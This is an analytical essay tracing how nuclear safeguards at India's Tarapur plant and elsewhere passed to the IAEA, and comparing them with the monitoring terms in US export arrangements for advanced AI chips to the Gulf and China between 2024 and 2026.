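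In September the House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 against the shipment. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that stopping it required both chambers and that the Senate let it through by 48 to 46. The supply agreement had originally given the United States leverage over India, but by 1980 Carter was defending further deliveries partly as something the United States had to provide in return for controls that India had accepted in 1963.

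### France as substitute supplier

The vote only postponed the problem. In April 1981 an aide to President Reagan told Indian officials that the United States would stop supplying fuel but keep control of the spent fuel, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past. By then, Indian officials had publicly claimed that India alone owned the spent fuel and had a right to reprocess it without American consent, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *India, US likely to part ways on nuclear accord*.

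In July 1982 the United States and India agreed that France would supply the uranium in place of the United States. The 1963 agreement would otherwise "remain intact", India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told the upper house of the Indian parliament (Rajya Sabha, 1982). The IAEA went on applying safeguards under the 1971 agreement. The next year the United States also promised safety-related reactor parts if India could not buy them elsewhere, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Shultz pledges India parts for A-unit if it needs them* (1983).

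The French arrangement did not settle whether India had the right to reprocess spent fuel. *Making A Mess*, an Indian editorial in the Girilal Jain Archive, criticised the government for releasing the Americans from their obligation without first securing that right.

### Who broke the bargain?

The United States had promised to supply India with fuel for Tarapur. In April 1981 Narasimha Rao told the Parliament of India (1981) that deliveries had slowed after the United States changed its procedures in 1975, and that the 1978 law then made stricter safeguards a condition of supply. Morarji Desai had conceded as prime minister that the United States had not formally broken the agreement. The Girilal Jain Archive's *Breach of an agreement* argued that it had done so in substance, by adding a new condition to an existing commitment.

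American critics of India pointed to the 1974 test and to what India said it would do with the plutonium. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* (1984) argued that India had already breached the agreement by claiming that from 1993 it could use the plutonium for anything, including weapons. On this view, the United States could get France to suspend deliveries until India gave assurances. Americans disagreed about the agreement, which Rowen had read as leaving the United States no rights after 1993.

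The agreement's text favours India on fuel. The United States promised to meet all of Tarapur's fuel requirements and did not make this depend on safeguards at other Indian plants. It could suspend the agreement if India broke its guarantees, but the 1974 device did not use Tarapur's fuel. The article that made equipment exports subject to American licensing laws expressly excluded nuclear fuel.

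India was still not free to do as it liked with the spent fuel. It had made its acceptance of safeguards on equipment conditional on exclusive American supply, but not its guarantee of peaceful use. India owned the fuel, but could reprocess it at home only after both governments had determined that safeguards would work there. The American position on reprocessing was weaker than it sounded, because the test was whether inspection would be effective, and in August 1980 India and the IAEA had agreed on detailed arrangements for inspecting the work.

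### The expiry of 1993

Inspections at Tarapur had become routine by the time the agreements expired. IAEA inspectors tracked the fuel from fabrication to storage, and two remote-controlled cameras recorded the fuel elements continuously (Shivanand, *Business India*, October 25-November 7, 1993). The cooperation agreement expired on 24 October 1993, and the trilateral agreement expired with it.

France had announced it would stop supplying uranium at the same time. R. R. Subramanian, an Indian defence analyst, said India should now do as it liked with the spent fuel, according to the India Environment Portal's *France stops supply of uranium*.

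On 19 August the Indian government had written to the IAEA that it meant to run Tarapur for many more years, perhaps on a mixture of uranium and plutonium oxides, and would soon begin reprocessing the spent fuel to obtain the plutonium. It also offered to continue safeguards voluntarily, in an agreement with the IAEA alone. The IAEA's Board approved a first exchange of letters on 4 October, which extended the old terms from the day they expired to the end of the year, and a second that extended them to 1 March 1994, when a permanent agreement took effect. The letters and the new terms are in the IAEA's *Accord avec le Gouvernement indien relatif à l'application de garanties* (1994).

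| Subject | 1971 agreement | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | India, United States, IAEA | India, IAEA |
| Inspection terms | American rights under the 1963 agreement | The IAEA's own rules, INFCIRC/66/Rev.2 |
| Reactors | Listed as supplied equipment | Covered while they hold safeguarded material |
| Forbidden uses | Any military purpose | Any military purpose or nuclear explosive |
| Disputes | No tribunal | Three arbitrators |
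| Duration | Until the cooperation agreement ended, or six months' notice | Until safeguards end on every item, or both parties agree |

The reactors were no longer under safeguards simply because they were imported, which partly met India's old objection on principle. In practice, they would stay covered as long as they held safeguarded fuel. In return, India accepted a ban on any nuclear explosive, which closed the gap in the 1963 wording, and gave up its right to withdraw by giving notice.

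Safeguards survived the loss of the American supplier because in 1971 the two governments had handed inspections to an organisation that was not a party to the fuel dispute. India could quarrel with Washington for a decade without having to expel American inspectors, and none of the three parties used its right to leave. But the IAEA's authority still depended on the supply agreement remaining in force. When the agreement ended, the text containing the American fallback right had also expired and the United States had no fuel to withhold, so only India's consent kept the plutonium under inspection.

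India probably agreed to continued inspections out of self-interest. It still needed enriched uranium for Tarapur, and a new supplier was likely to expect safeguards. China and later Russia did sell it fuel. A government that wanted the plutonium for weapons more than the electricity could have let the inspections lapse. The 1994 agreement removed this weakness for the material at Tarapur by tying the duration of safeguards to the material itself.

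The dispute over reprocessing lasted longer. The United States and India did not sign terms for reprocessing American-origin fuel until July 2010, under a new cooperation agreement of 2008. Down To Earth's *US lifts embargo* (1994) was therefore premature in taking the IAEA's clearance of the mixed-oxide plan as a sign that the United States had conceded India's right to reprocess. The 2010 terms limited reprocessing to two new Indian plants under IAEA safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. India had built neither plant by June 2012. The United States also kept a right to suspend its consent, which Chellaney (2010), in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, compared to the cut-off that had left Tarapur "high and dry".

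## From transferred inspections to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and why the transfer worked

Inspections at Tarapur were tied to particular reactors and fuel because India never joined the NPT. That treaty, signed in 1968, extended IAEA safeguards to all peaceful nuclear material held by members without nuclear weapons. The officials who began the American transfer did not foresee this. They saw IAEA safeguards as a stopgap until the great powers agreed to disarm. But by the time the treaty entered into force in March 1970, the transfers had helped give the IAEA a working inspectorate.

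### What the IAEA had gained by 1970

In June 1964 the IAEA had safeguards agreements with 11 states, covering 36 reactors. Six years later its Board had approved agreements with 32 states, covering 68 research reactors, 10 power reactors and four fuel plants. The safeguards budget rose from $354,000 in 1965 to $1,272,000 in 1970, according to Fischer. These totals include British and Canadian supplies and the IAEA's own projects, but American transfers made up a large part of the work. The United States had completed about 21 transfers by the early 1970s, according to the Australian *Cablegram from Embassy in Washington to Department of Foreign Affairs*.

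The staff had also practised at the kind of plant that is hardest to inspect. In August and September 1967, ten inspectors followed about ten tons of spent fuel from the Yankee reactor through a reprocessing plant at West Valley, New York. Less than 0.3 per cent of the nuclear material was unaccounted for. For 100 kilograms of plutonium, about what Yankee made in a year, 0.3 per cent would be 300 grams. The result was far better than the 2 or 3 per cent considered achievable in earlier disarmament studies, although it came from a single trial with a cooperative operator.

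Suppliers were also getting used to reporting. In April 1965 the United States began to inform the IAEA of all its transfers of nuclear material, and over the next two years Canada and Norway agreed to do the same.

### From listed supplies to a whole country

At the IAEA's General Conference in 1966, Poland and Czechoslovakia offered to put all their nuclear activities under safeguards if West Germany did the same. Norway proposed this for every state without nuclear weapons, and the NPT made it a general rule. The treaty also bars its members from exporting nuclear material or specialised equipment to states without nuclear weapons except under safeguards. This partly addressed Sterling Cole's old worry that suppliers would compete by offering lighter inspections.

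The IAEA still had to decide what the new safeguards would involve. A committee open to all its members worked on this from June 1970 to March 1971, and 48 states took part. The Board approved the result, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153.

Under the older rules, INFCIRC/66, inspectors worked from a list of supplies. Under INFCIRC/153 the state first reports everything it has. It must run a national accounting system and divide its plants into "material balance areas", zones in which operators measure whatever enters and leaves. For each area the IAEA calculates how much is missing:

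material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

For example, if a plant starts with 500 kilograms of material, receives 200, ships 180 and then counts 519.2, it cannot account for 0.8 kilograms. Someone may have taken it, or the measurements may be slightly off, so the IAEA has to give the limits of accuracy along with the figure.

| Subject | INFCIRC/66 | INFCIRC/153 |
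|---|---|---|
| What safeguards cover | Listed supplies and what the state makes with them | All nuclear material in peaceful activities |
| Equipment | Can be covered | Not covered |
| Forbidden uses | Any military purpose | Nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosives |
| Duration | Often that of the supply agreement | As long as the state belongs to the NPT |

The new rules covered far more material but were narrower in other ways. Delegates from Euratom countries got the rules limited to nuclear material and routine inspections confined to "strategic points", places in a plant that the state and the IAEA agree on in advance. Japan wanted the IAEA to check only that each country's accounting system was operating, but the United States and the Soviet Union insisted that inspectors make their own measurements.

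Japan and the Euratom members without nuclear weapons refused to ratify the treaty until they knew exactly what inspection would mean for them. The Euratom governments wanted their own organisation to apply the safeguards, with the IAEA making only spot checks. The IAEA refused, and the two sides settled on parallel inspections, with Euratom's inspectors spending more days at each plant. Japan obtained similar terms, on condition that its national system became as effective and independent as Euratom's. The IAEA's negotiators justified these arrangements on technical grounds. Fischer, then a senior IAEA official, calls that "a convenient fiction", since the IAEA needed West Germany and Japan to ratify. Both agreements came into force in 1977.

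### What happened to the trilateral agreements

A country that joined the NPT after a transfer could have had two sets of IAEA safeguards on the same American fuel. INFCIRC/153 lets such a state ask for a clause suspending the older set while its NPT safeguards agreement is in force. If the supplier was a party to the old agreement, the IAEA also obtained the supplier's consent to the suspension.

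American officials were cautious about this because the two sets of safeguards did not match. Australia's 1966 trilateral agreement covered a wider range of materials, including the heavy water in its HIFAR research reactor, according to the Australian Department of Foreign Affairs' *Cablegram from Department of Foreign Affairs to Embassy in Washington*. It also prohibited all military use, whereas INFCIRC/153 lets a state withdraw material for non-explosive military purposes, such as submarine propulsion, once it has made arrangements with the IAEA. The United States therefore proposed to suspend the old safeguards only "to the extent" that the new ones applied. It had already moved five other trilateral agreements to NPT safeguards on this principle. The Australian protocol took effect on 10 July 1974, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to the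 Bilateral Agreement* (1974). Thailand later agreed with the United States and the IAEA to end both its trilateral agreement and the protocol that had suspended it, according to the IAEA's *The Text of a Protocol Between the Agency and the Governments*.

In South Korea, the change revived an argument over fallback rights. The United States had suspended its inspection rights in 1968 for as long as its supplies were on the IAEA's trilateral inventory. After South Korea's NPT safeguards agreement of 1975, the IAEA stopped keeping that inventory, and American officials concluded that the United States could use its rights again. Lee, Oh and Yang, in *A Study on the Conclusion of a Protocol to Suspend Trilateral Safeguards*, explain that the United States wanted assurance that its supplies would not go to military uses the NPT allowed. It offered to suspend its rights again in return for South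 Korea's promise to sign a protocol if the question ever arose.

The American reading follows the wording of the 1968 agreement but is harder to reconcile with the 1972 cooperation agreement, in which the United States accepted that NPT safeguards would remove the need for it to use its rights.

Japan and the United States avoided the problem by writing a yearly exchange of inventories into their new 1987 cooperation agreement. Their trilateral agreement expired the following year.

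### Which conditions made the transfer possible

The table compares seven possible explanations for the transfer across four cases. Four cases are too few to establish which explanations are correct, particularly as Euratom is the only one without a transfer, but they can show which conditions were absent in some of the cases where a transfer took place.

| Condition | Japan (1963) | Israel (1965) | India (1971) | Euratom (no transfer) |
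|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA rules agreed first | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not when it made its agreement in 1958 |
| Handover clause | Since 1958 | Added in the 1965 extension | Since 1963, in stages | Consultation only |
| Supplier leverage | Hardly used | Used | Used | Not used |
| Soviet support for the rules | Only just | Yes | Yes | Not in 1958 |
| Small reactors | Mostly | Yes | No | No |
| American fallback rights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Does not apply |
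| Gain to the recipient | One inspectorate instead of three | Fuel, and hopes of a desalination plant | A power station and a loan | Little |

Agreed rules look necessary for a transfer on any scale. Japan proposed in September 1958 that the IAEA inspect its American supplies. The United States accepted, but only "when the Agency is prepared to undertake this service", and the IAEA did not produce even its first rules until 1961. Without general rules, the IAEA's Board had needed days to approve safeguards for one Japanese reactor. But rules alone were not enough, because Euratom kept its separate system even after the IAEA had adopted rules.

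The recipient also had to consent, so accepting the transfer had to be better for it than refusing. Japan gained from the change of inspector itself. Israel and India gained mainly from the supplies they received in return, which were also the supplier's source of leverage. A transfer needed either an attractive offer or a credible threat, but not always both.

Fischer puts more weight on the threat. He writes that every American partner except Japan at first objected strenuously, but gave way because they needed fuel and their agreements were coming up for amendment. This is too sweeping, since at least eight partners said in 1960 that they were already negotiating a transfer, but it fits Israel and Turkey well. The United States also had to be willing to use its leverage, and it was not willing to use it on Euratom.

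There is a similar disagreement about why states joined the treaty. *Roundtable Review 15-35* (Craig, Amadae and colleagues, 2024) discusses Rebecca Davis Gibbons's book *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, which attributes states' adherence to the NPT mainly to American power and diplomacy. One reviewer, Nicholas Miller, accepts most of this but thinks Gibbons understates coercion. Another, Michal Onderco, gives more credit to other governments. Both critics find some support in the 1960s, when Washington threatened to let Turkey's agreement lapse and Japan asked for IAEA inspection without being pushed.

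Soviet consent helped the transfer but was probably not necessary. Western governments had passed the 1961 rules over Soviet opposition, and Japan had asked for a transfer long before the Soviet Union changed its policy in 1963. Soviet support made it harder for reluctant governments to dismiss the system as a Western scheme. That support was essential to the NPT, because the treaty would have had little point if one of the two largest nuclear powers had opposed inspection.

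Low stakes helped the transfer a great deal. Eleven of the thirteen plants on Japan's first list were small reactors or critical facilities, which are experimental assemblies with almost no power output. A government could accept inspectors there without exposing much of commercial value. A transfer also worked at Tarapur, a large power station, but it took more than seven years. By 1967 even Japan was worried about its trade secrets, but it already had four years' experience of IAEA inspectors.

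The handover clauses and fallback rights seem to have been helpful but not necessary. A handover clause spared governments from reopening the whole supply agreement, but Israel and the United States added one when they needed it. Fallback rights gave the United States some protection, but it did without them in its 1974 agreements with Mexico and Yugoslavia.

### Monitors that can hide a violation

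Chet Holifield had suggested in 1962 that international inspectors would be more objective than American ones. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Carnegie and Carson study the related possibility that a government will choose to hide a violation it discovers, and they model this as a game in the appendix.

Country A may secretly build nuclear weapons despite a ban. Country B would comply with the ban if A did, but would build weapons of its own if it knew that A had them. A monitor sees what A does. If the monitor is a state such as the United States, it can report the violation or, at some disadvantage to itself, conceal it. After a report, A either gives up its weapons or accepts sanctions, and B then decides what to do.

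In one outcome of the game, the monitor reports A only if sanctions would make it stop. If A is too determined, a report would merely lead B to arm as well, so the monitor conceals the violation. B therefore cannot tell whether silence means that A is innocent. It goes on complying only if:

V − b > h × d

Here V is the value to B of upholding the ban when A does not, b is the net benefit B would get from weapons whatever A does, d is the extra security B would get from matching A's weapons, and h is the probability that A is too determined to stop. If V is 5, b is 3 and d is 6, B complies as long as h is below one third. If h is higher, B arms because it suspects that A will.

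An international monitor in this model must report every violation. B can therefore trust the monitor's silence, but will arm whenever the monitor reports a violation that sanctions cannot reverse. A state monitor may prevent more proliferation in the short term because it can conceal such violations. Carnegie and Carson expect B to stop trusting the state monitor's silence after repeated concealment, which favours the international monitor in the long term. They argue this last point informally, without solving a repeated version of the game.

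The results depend on the strong assumptions that the monitor never misses a violation, that a state monitor knows how determined A is, and that an international monitor cannot conceal anything. The IAEA comes fairly close to meeting the last one. Samples its inspectors took in North Korea in 1992 showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. When North Korea refused further access, the IAEA's Board reported the country to the UN Security Council, though the council failed to make it comply.

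The assumption that the monitor sees everything is much less realistic. India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a reactor that the IAEA did not inspect. American officials told their embassy to keep its public comments "low-key", while intelligence analysts expected India to go on to make weapons. Even after the transfer, the American government could still keep quiet about what it learned from intelligence. The model therefore supports a fairly narrow case for transferring inspections. Where the IAEA has access, other countries have better reason to trust its silence than a supplier's, because the supplier has its own interests.

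### Iraq and undeclared material

Item-by-item safeguards did not cover anything a country built or bought without them, such as India's and Israel's uninspected reactors. The NPT was meant to close this gap, but in practice inspectors still mainly checked what a state declared. Iraq, for example, had joined the treaty and accepted safeguards under INFCIRC/153. After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA used much wider powers from the UN Security Council and found that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium and design a bomb.

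Some of this work took place at the Tuwaitha research centre, in buildings next to ones that IAEA inspectors had been visiting. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, describe how the rules helped Iraq hide it. Inspectors had no routine access to the buildings where the work was done. Iraq also produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate, which it did not have to report because the material was not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment. It did not have to tell the IAEA about a new enrichment plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. Iraq did not touch its declared stock of imported concentrate, so the IAEA's accounts of that material gave no warning.

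In the year before the war, other governments intercepted some of Iraq's purchases of enrichment equipment but did not inform the IAEA. Rosenthal and colleagues note that this intelligence might not have identified any sites to inspect. Even so, these governments knew more than the IAEA and concealed it, as states do in Carnegie and Carson's model, or at least stayed silent.

In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives inspectors wider access and more information about research, manufacturing and exports. It also lets them take environmental samples at places other than declared plants. Each state decides whether to accept it. By August 2026, 55 of the 65 states that had nuclear facilities but no recognised nuclear weapons had accepted it, according to Carlson (2026).

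Saudi Arabia had not. Carlson understands that it has instead made a bilateral safeguards agreement with the United States that is not yet public and proposes some IAEA involvement in checking the most sensitive areas of the two countries' nuclear cooperation.

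## Monitoring terms in US AI compute agreements, 2024–2026

The United States has not published its nuclear safeguards agreement with Saudi Arabia or the security conditions under which it let a Saudi company buy advanced AI chips in November 2025. It gave a company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) a similar approval. The 1958 cooperation agreement with Japan publicly stated what American inspectors were entitled to see there, but only the governments and companies involved know what monitoring the Gulf chip approvals allow. Most of the monitoring rights that the United States has published come from its own export rules, which apply to companies and do not oblige foreign governments to admit inspectors.

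### Chips, data centres and export licences

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, originally designed for drawing images. The American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones. Training a large AI model takes thousands of these chips working together, often for months, and running it for the public takes many more. Companies keep the chips in data centres, which are buildings full of networked servers with power and cooling equipment. The industry calls this processing capacity "compute".

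Monitoring terms for AI have to cover who uses the chips as well as where they are, because a data centre's owner can rent out compute over the internet to customers on another continent. A government that wanted to make a bomb from reactor fuel had to take the fuel out of the reactor, but a foreign army could use a data centre's chips without moving them.

An export licence is official permission to send a particular item abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides when one is needed, based on the item, its destination, its user and its purpose. BIS can attach conditions to a licence and can fine a company that breaks them or cut off its supplies. American export rules also follow goods after the first sale, much as the AEC's principle of "pursuit" followed plutonium. A foreign buyer may need permission to transfer a chip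 to another country, or to another company in the same country.

American officials have no automatic right to inspect exported chips abroad. BIS posts export control officers overseas to carry out end-use checks. In these visits, the officers see whether goods are where the exporter declared and are being used as the buyer promised. They need the company's cooperation and usually the host government's. Under an October 2022 policy, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts to put the company on a list of buyers it cannot verify. After another 60 days, it can begin to cut the company off from most American goods. Access therefore depends on the threat to future supplies, whereas in the nuclear case the recipient government had agreed to it by treaty.

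### From general rules to separate deals

In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a standing approval for foreign data centres, called Data Center VEU (validated end user). Under the rule, a trusted company that met certain conditions could receive chips and other controlled equipment without a new licence for each shipment. In deciding whom to approve, the government considered whether a company would accept on-site reviews by American officials. This provision is the closest in any published text from these years to the access clause in a cooperation agreement, although consent came from the company rather than the state.

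The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have gone further, with a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer intended to replace the rule. BIS formally repealed it in November.

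Country deals, company approvals and narrower rules followed. In the Gulf, these mainly concern G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, Saudi Arabia's national AI company.

| Arrangement | Date | Binds | Public text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 assurances | April 2024 | The two companies | Descriptions only |
| US–UAE AI partnership | May 2025 | Both governments, with unclear legal force | Official summaries |
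| Approvals for G42 and Humain | November 2025 | The two companies | Number of chips, but not the conditions |
| Licence policy for sales to China | January 2026 | Exporters and buyers | Full rule |
| Preferential treatment for the UAE | July 2026 | Exporters and approved recipients | Full rule |
| Remote access rule | November 2026 | Exporters and data centre operators | Full rule |

In July 2025, President Trump also ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to software. The groups of companies that take part must comply with the ordinary export controls, so the order added no inspection rights.

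### The promises in the Gulf

Microsoft and G42 announced a $1.5 billion partnership in April 2024. It was based on a "first-of-its-kind Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Despite the name, the assurances came from the companies, which promised both governments that they would develop and use AI securely. Neither the companies nor the governments have published the text, so outsiders cannot tell what G42 must report, whether American officials may enter its data centres or what the penalty is for a breach. Microsoft is well placed to monitor G42, but it also has a financial interest in the partnership going smoothly.

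A year later the two governments made an agreement of their own, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* describes "joint commitments" to protect technology, and a one-gigawatt data centre that will meet "robust US security standards". The data centre is the first part of a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. If each advanced chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, one gigawatt would run roughly 500,000 of them. An inspector could not check compliance against phrases like "robust US security standards", and the governments have not published the underlying agreement.

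The White House said the UAE had promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with "strong protections to prevent the diversion of U.S.-origin technology", and to help build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report published by KSL, gives these details. It also cites unnamed sources who expected the UAE to be able to import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, but the official statements did not mention this figure.

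The most specific public description of the monitoring is in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*. Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, wrote that approved Emirati organisations would work inside a "Regulated Technology Environment". This is a set of physical and cybersecurity rules, with "regular audits, third-party validations, and active oversight by both nations' governments". Oversight by both governments would give the UAE a larger part in the monitoring than Japan had in 1958, when its officials could only accompany the American inspectors. But the ambassador was promoting the partnership, and his description leaves out who chooses the auditors, how often they visit and whether they report to Washington.

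The US and UAE governments held the first meeting of a joint working group on 26 March 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*. G42's regulated environment was already operating by then, and the company was improving it to meet "jointly agreed security and governance requirements", according to UAE Preferred's *US UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership*. So detailed requirements exist, though the public cannot read them.

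At the same meeting, the American side called its commitments "ironclad", including continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance". The compliance condition presumably lets the United States withhold chips if G42 does not meet the security requirements. Calling the commitments "ironclad" could make that harder, as the American promise to fuel Tarapur made it harder to withhold fuel from India.

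BIS issued the first licences under the partnership in October 2025, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in The National's *US 'approves first Nvidia chips' to the UAE to deepen AI partnership* (2025). In November it allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the Commerce Department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". BIS was to work with both companies to monitor their compliance, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*.

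This condition is almost all the public knows about monitoring in Saudi Arabia. The approvals also followed an AI partnership between the American and Saudi governments, but no Saudi official has described audits in as much detail as Al Otaiba has.

Even analysts who favour the sales have asked for clearer terms. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) supports deeper US AI partnerships in the Gulf as a way to outbuild China, but it urges the Commerce Department to publish the requirements, which it says currently amount to a "vague mandate". The New Lines Institute (2026) also supports the partnership with the UAE, but noted that it was uncertain how the two countries would secure the chips over the long term and keep them from reaching others. The need to keep details such as guard schedules from thieves does not explain why the governments have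 withheld basic terms, such as who may inspect and how often.

### Licence-free chips for the UAE

In July 2026 BIS went from approving individual sales to naming recipients who need no licence at all. The text is in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Three groups in the UAE can now receive advanced chips without a licence:

- **Government agencies**, including the defence ministry and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
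- **G42 and Core42**, its cloud computing business.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries**: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI.

Other companies can apply to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

The US terms for the UAE serve a very different purpose from nuclear safeguards. The United States is trying to keep American AI chips away from China and other rivals, but it has not asked the UAE to use them only for peaceful ends, and the UAE's armed forces can now buy them directly.

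G42's place on the list expires on 6 April 2027, almost nine months after the rule took effect, unless BIS decides otherwise. To stay on it, G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies", a phrase the rule does not define. Otherwise they will have to apply for approval again. An American G42 would answer to American courts and regulators for everything it did, so the US government would depend less on promises from a foreign company. But its data centres would still be in Abu Dhabi, and American officials would still need the UAE's consent to enter them.

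The rule also removes one way to require audits and reports, because BIS normally attaches conditions to licences. Sales without a licence need another basis for monitoring, which the unpublished partnership terms may provide. The only monitoring the rule mentions is by a BIS export control officer in the UAE, who works with the local authorities to watch trade in sensitive goods. General restrictions on users and uses still apply. In a law firm's guide, *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) advise exporters to check that the final recipient and every end user, not just the purchaser, are on the list.

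### Conditions on sales to China

The United States has published more detailed conditions for China than for its partners in the Gulf, even though China is the rival it is trying to hold back. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to consider, case by case, some sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, after three years of refusing almost all of them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out what an exporter has to show.

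A company's shipments of a chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number it sells for use in the United States. The Chinese recipient must screen its customers rigorously so that nobody on a prohibited list can use the chips remotely. According to the Federal Register, every shipment must be tested before it leaves the United States.

Exporters can count shipments and laboratory staff can test chips on American soil, but customer screening happens in China, where the United States depends mainly on what the buyer reports.

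### The remote access rule of November 2026

Until recently, Chinese companies could often rent advanced chips that they were not allowed to buy. BIS advised in 2009 that supplying compute over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The administration then addressed the gap by regulation.

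The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it supplies large amounts of compute to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including for hidden Chinese ownership. It exempts systems that recommend products to shoppers or posts to social media users.

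The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles:

performance = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The threshold is then:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

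Suppose a Norwegian company bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 and now wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese firm's subsidiary. The company needs an American licence because those chips total 15.8 million units of processing performance, even though they would stay where they are. Renting out 700 would not require one. Supplying 500 chips from each of two sites run as one system still would, because the threshold applies to the combined total of linked data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the duty falls on whoever holds the chips, including an owner who took no part in the original sale.

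Data centres already supplying this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster called some of the rule's statements about the legality of those earlier services "contestable".

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports.

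The rule puts pressure on governments without requiring them to sign anything. If a country tolerates evasion, the Commerce Department may restrict imports from it, require new chip licences or lower its standing in the export system. These penalties are heavier than demanding the return of supplies, as a cooperation agreement allowed, and the United States can impose them alone.

But the rule depends on information that data centre operators hold. An operator knows who pays for its compute, but not always whom the customer is acting for or what the chips are calculating. If it keeps false records, American officials may learn of it only from a tip, an intelligence report or an end-use check that the host government permits. BIS has published no procedure like the AEC's counts of fuel elements for checking rented compute.

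### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require location checks on the chips themselves. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips abroad, so that officials could tell whether someone had smuggled them to a prohibited destination.

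The Secretary could choose among several mechanisms, including company statements and signals from the chip that reveal its location. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes text that also allows "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the place where the buyer was supposed to install the chips. Choosing audits would create the first general, published US inspection requirement for AI chips, while choosing company statements would change little.

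Rehman objects that the audits need only be periodic, so a company with enough warning could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. He or she cites nuclear inspections as the model for short notice. The IAEA normally gave a week's notice of its early routine visits, but the objection is still a good one for AI chips, because servers are easier to move than spent reactor fuel.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, has since told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives responded to the technical requirements in private with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite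 Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The act is one of three chip-security bills that senators want to attach to the annual defence bill. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a group of chip measures in the final bill for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress has not yet enacted them.

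### No handover clause

No published text of any of these arrangements provides for an international body to take over the monitoring. The unpublished Gulf terms could contain such a clause, but neither American nor Emirati officials have mentioned one. The nuclear cooperation agreements, by contrast, had a consultation clause before the IAEA existed.

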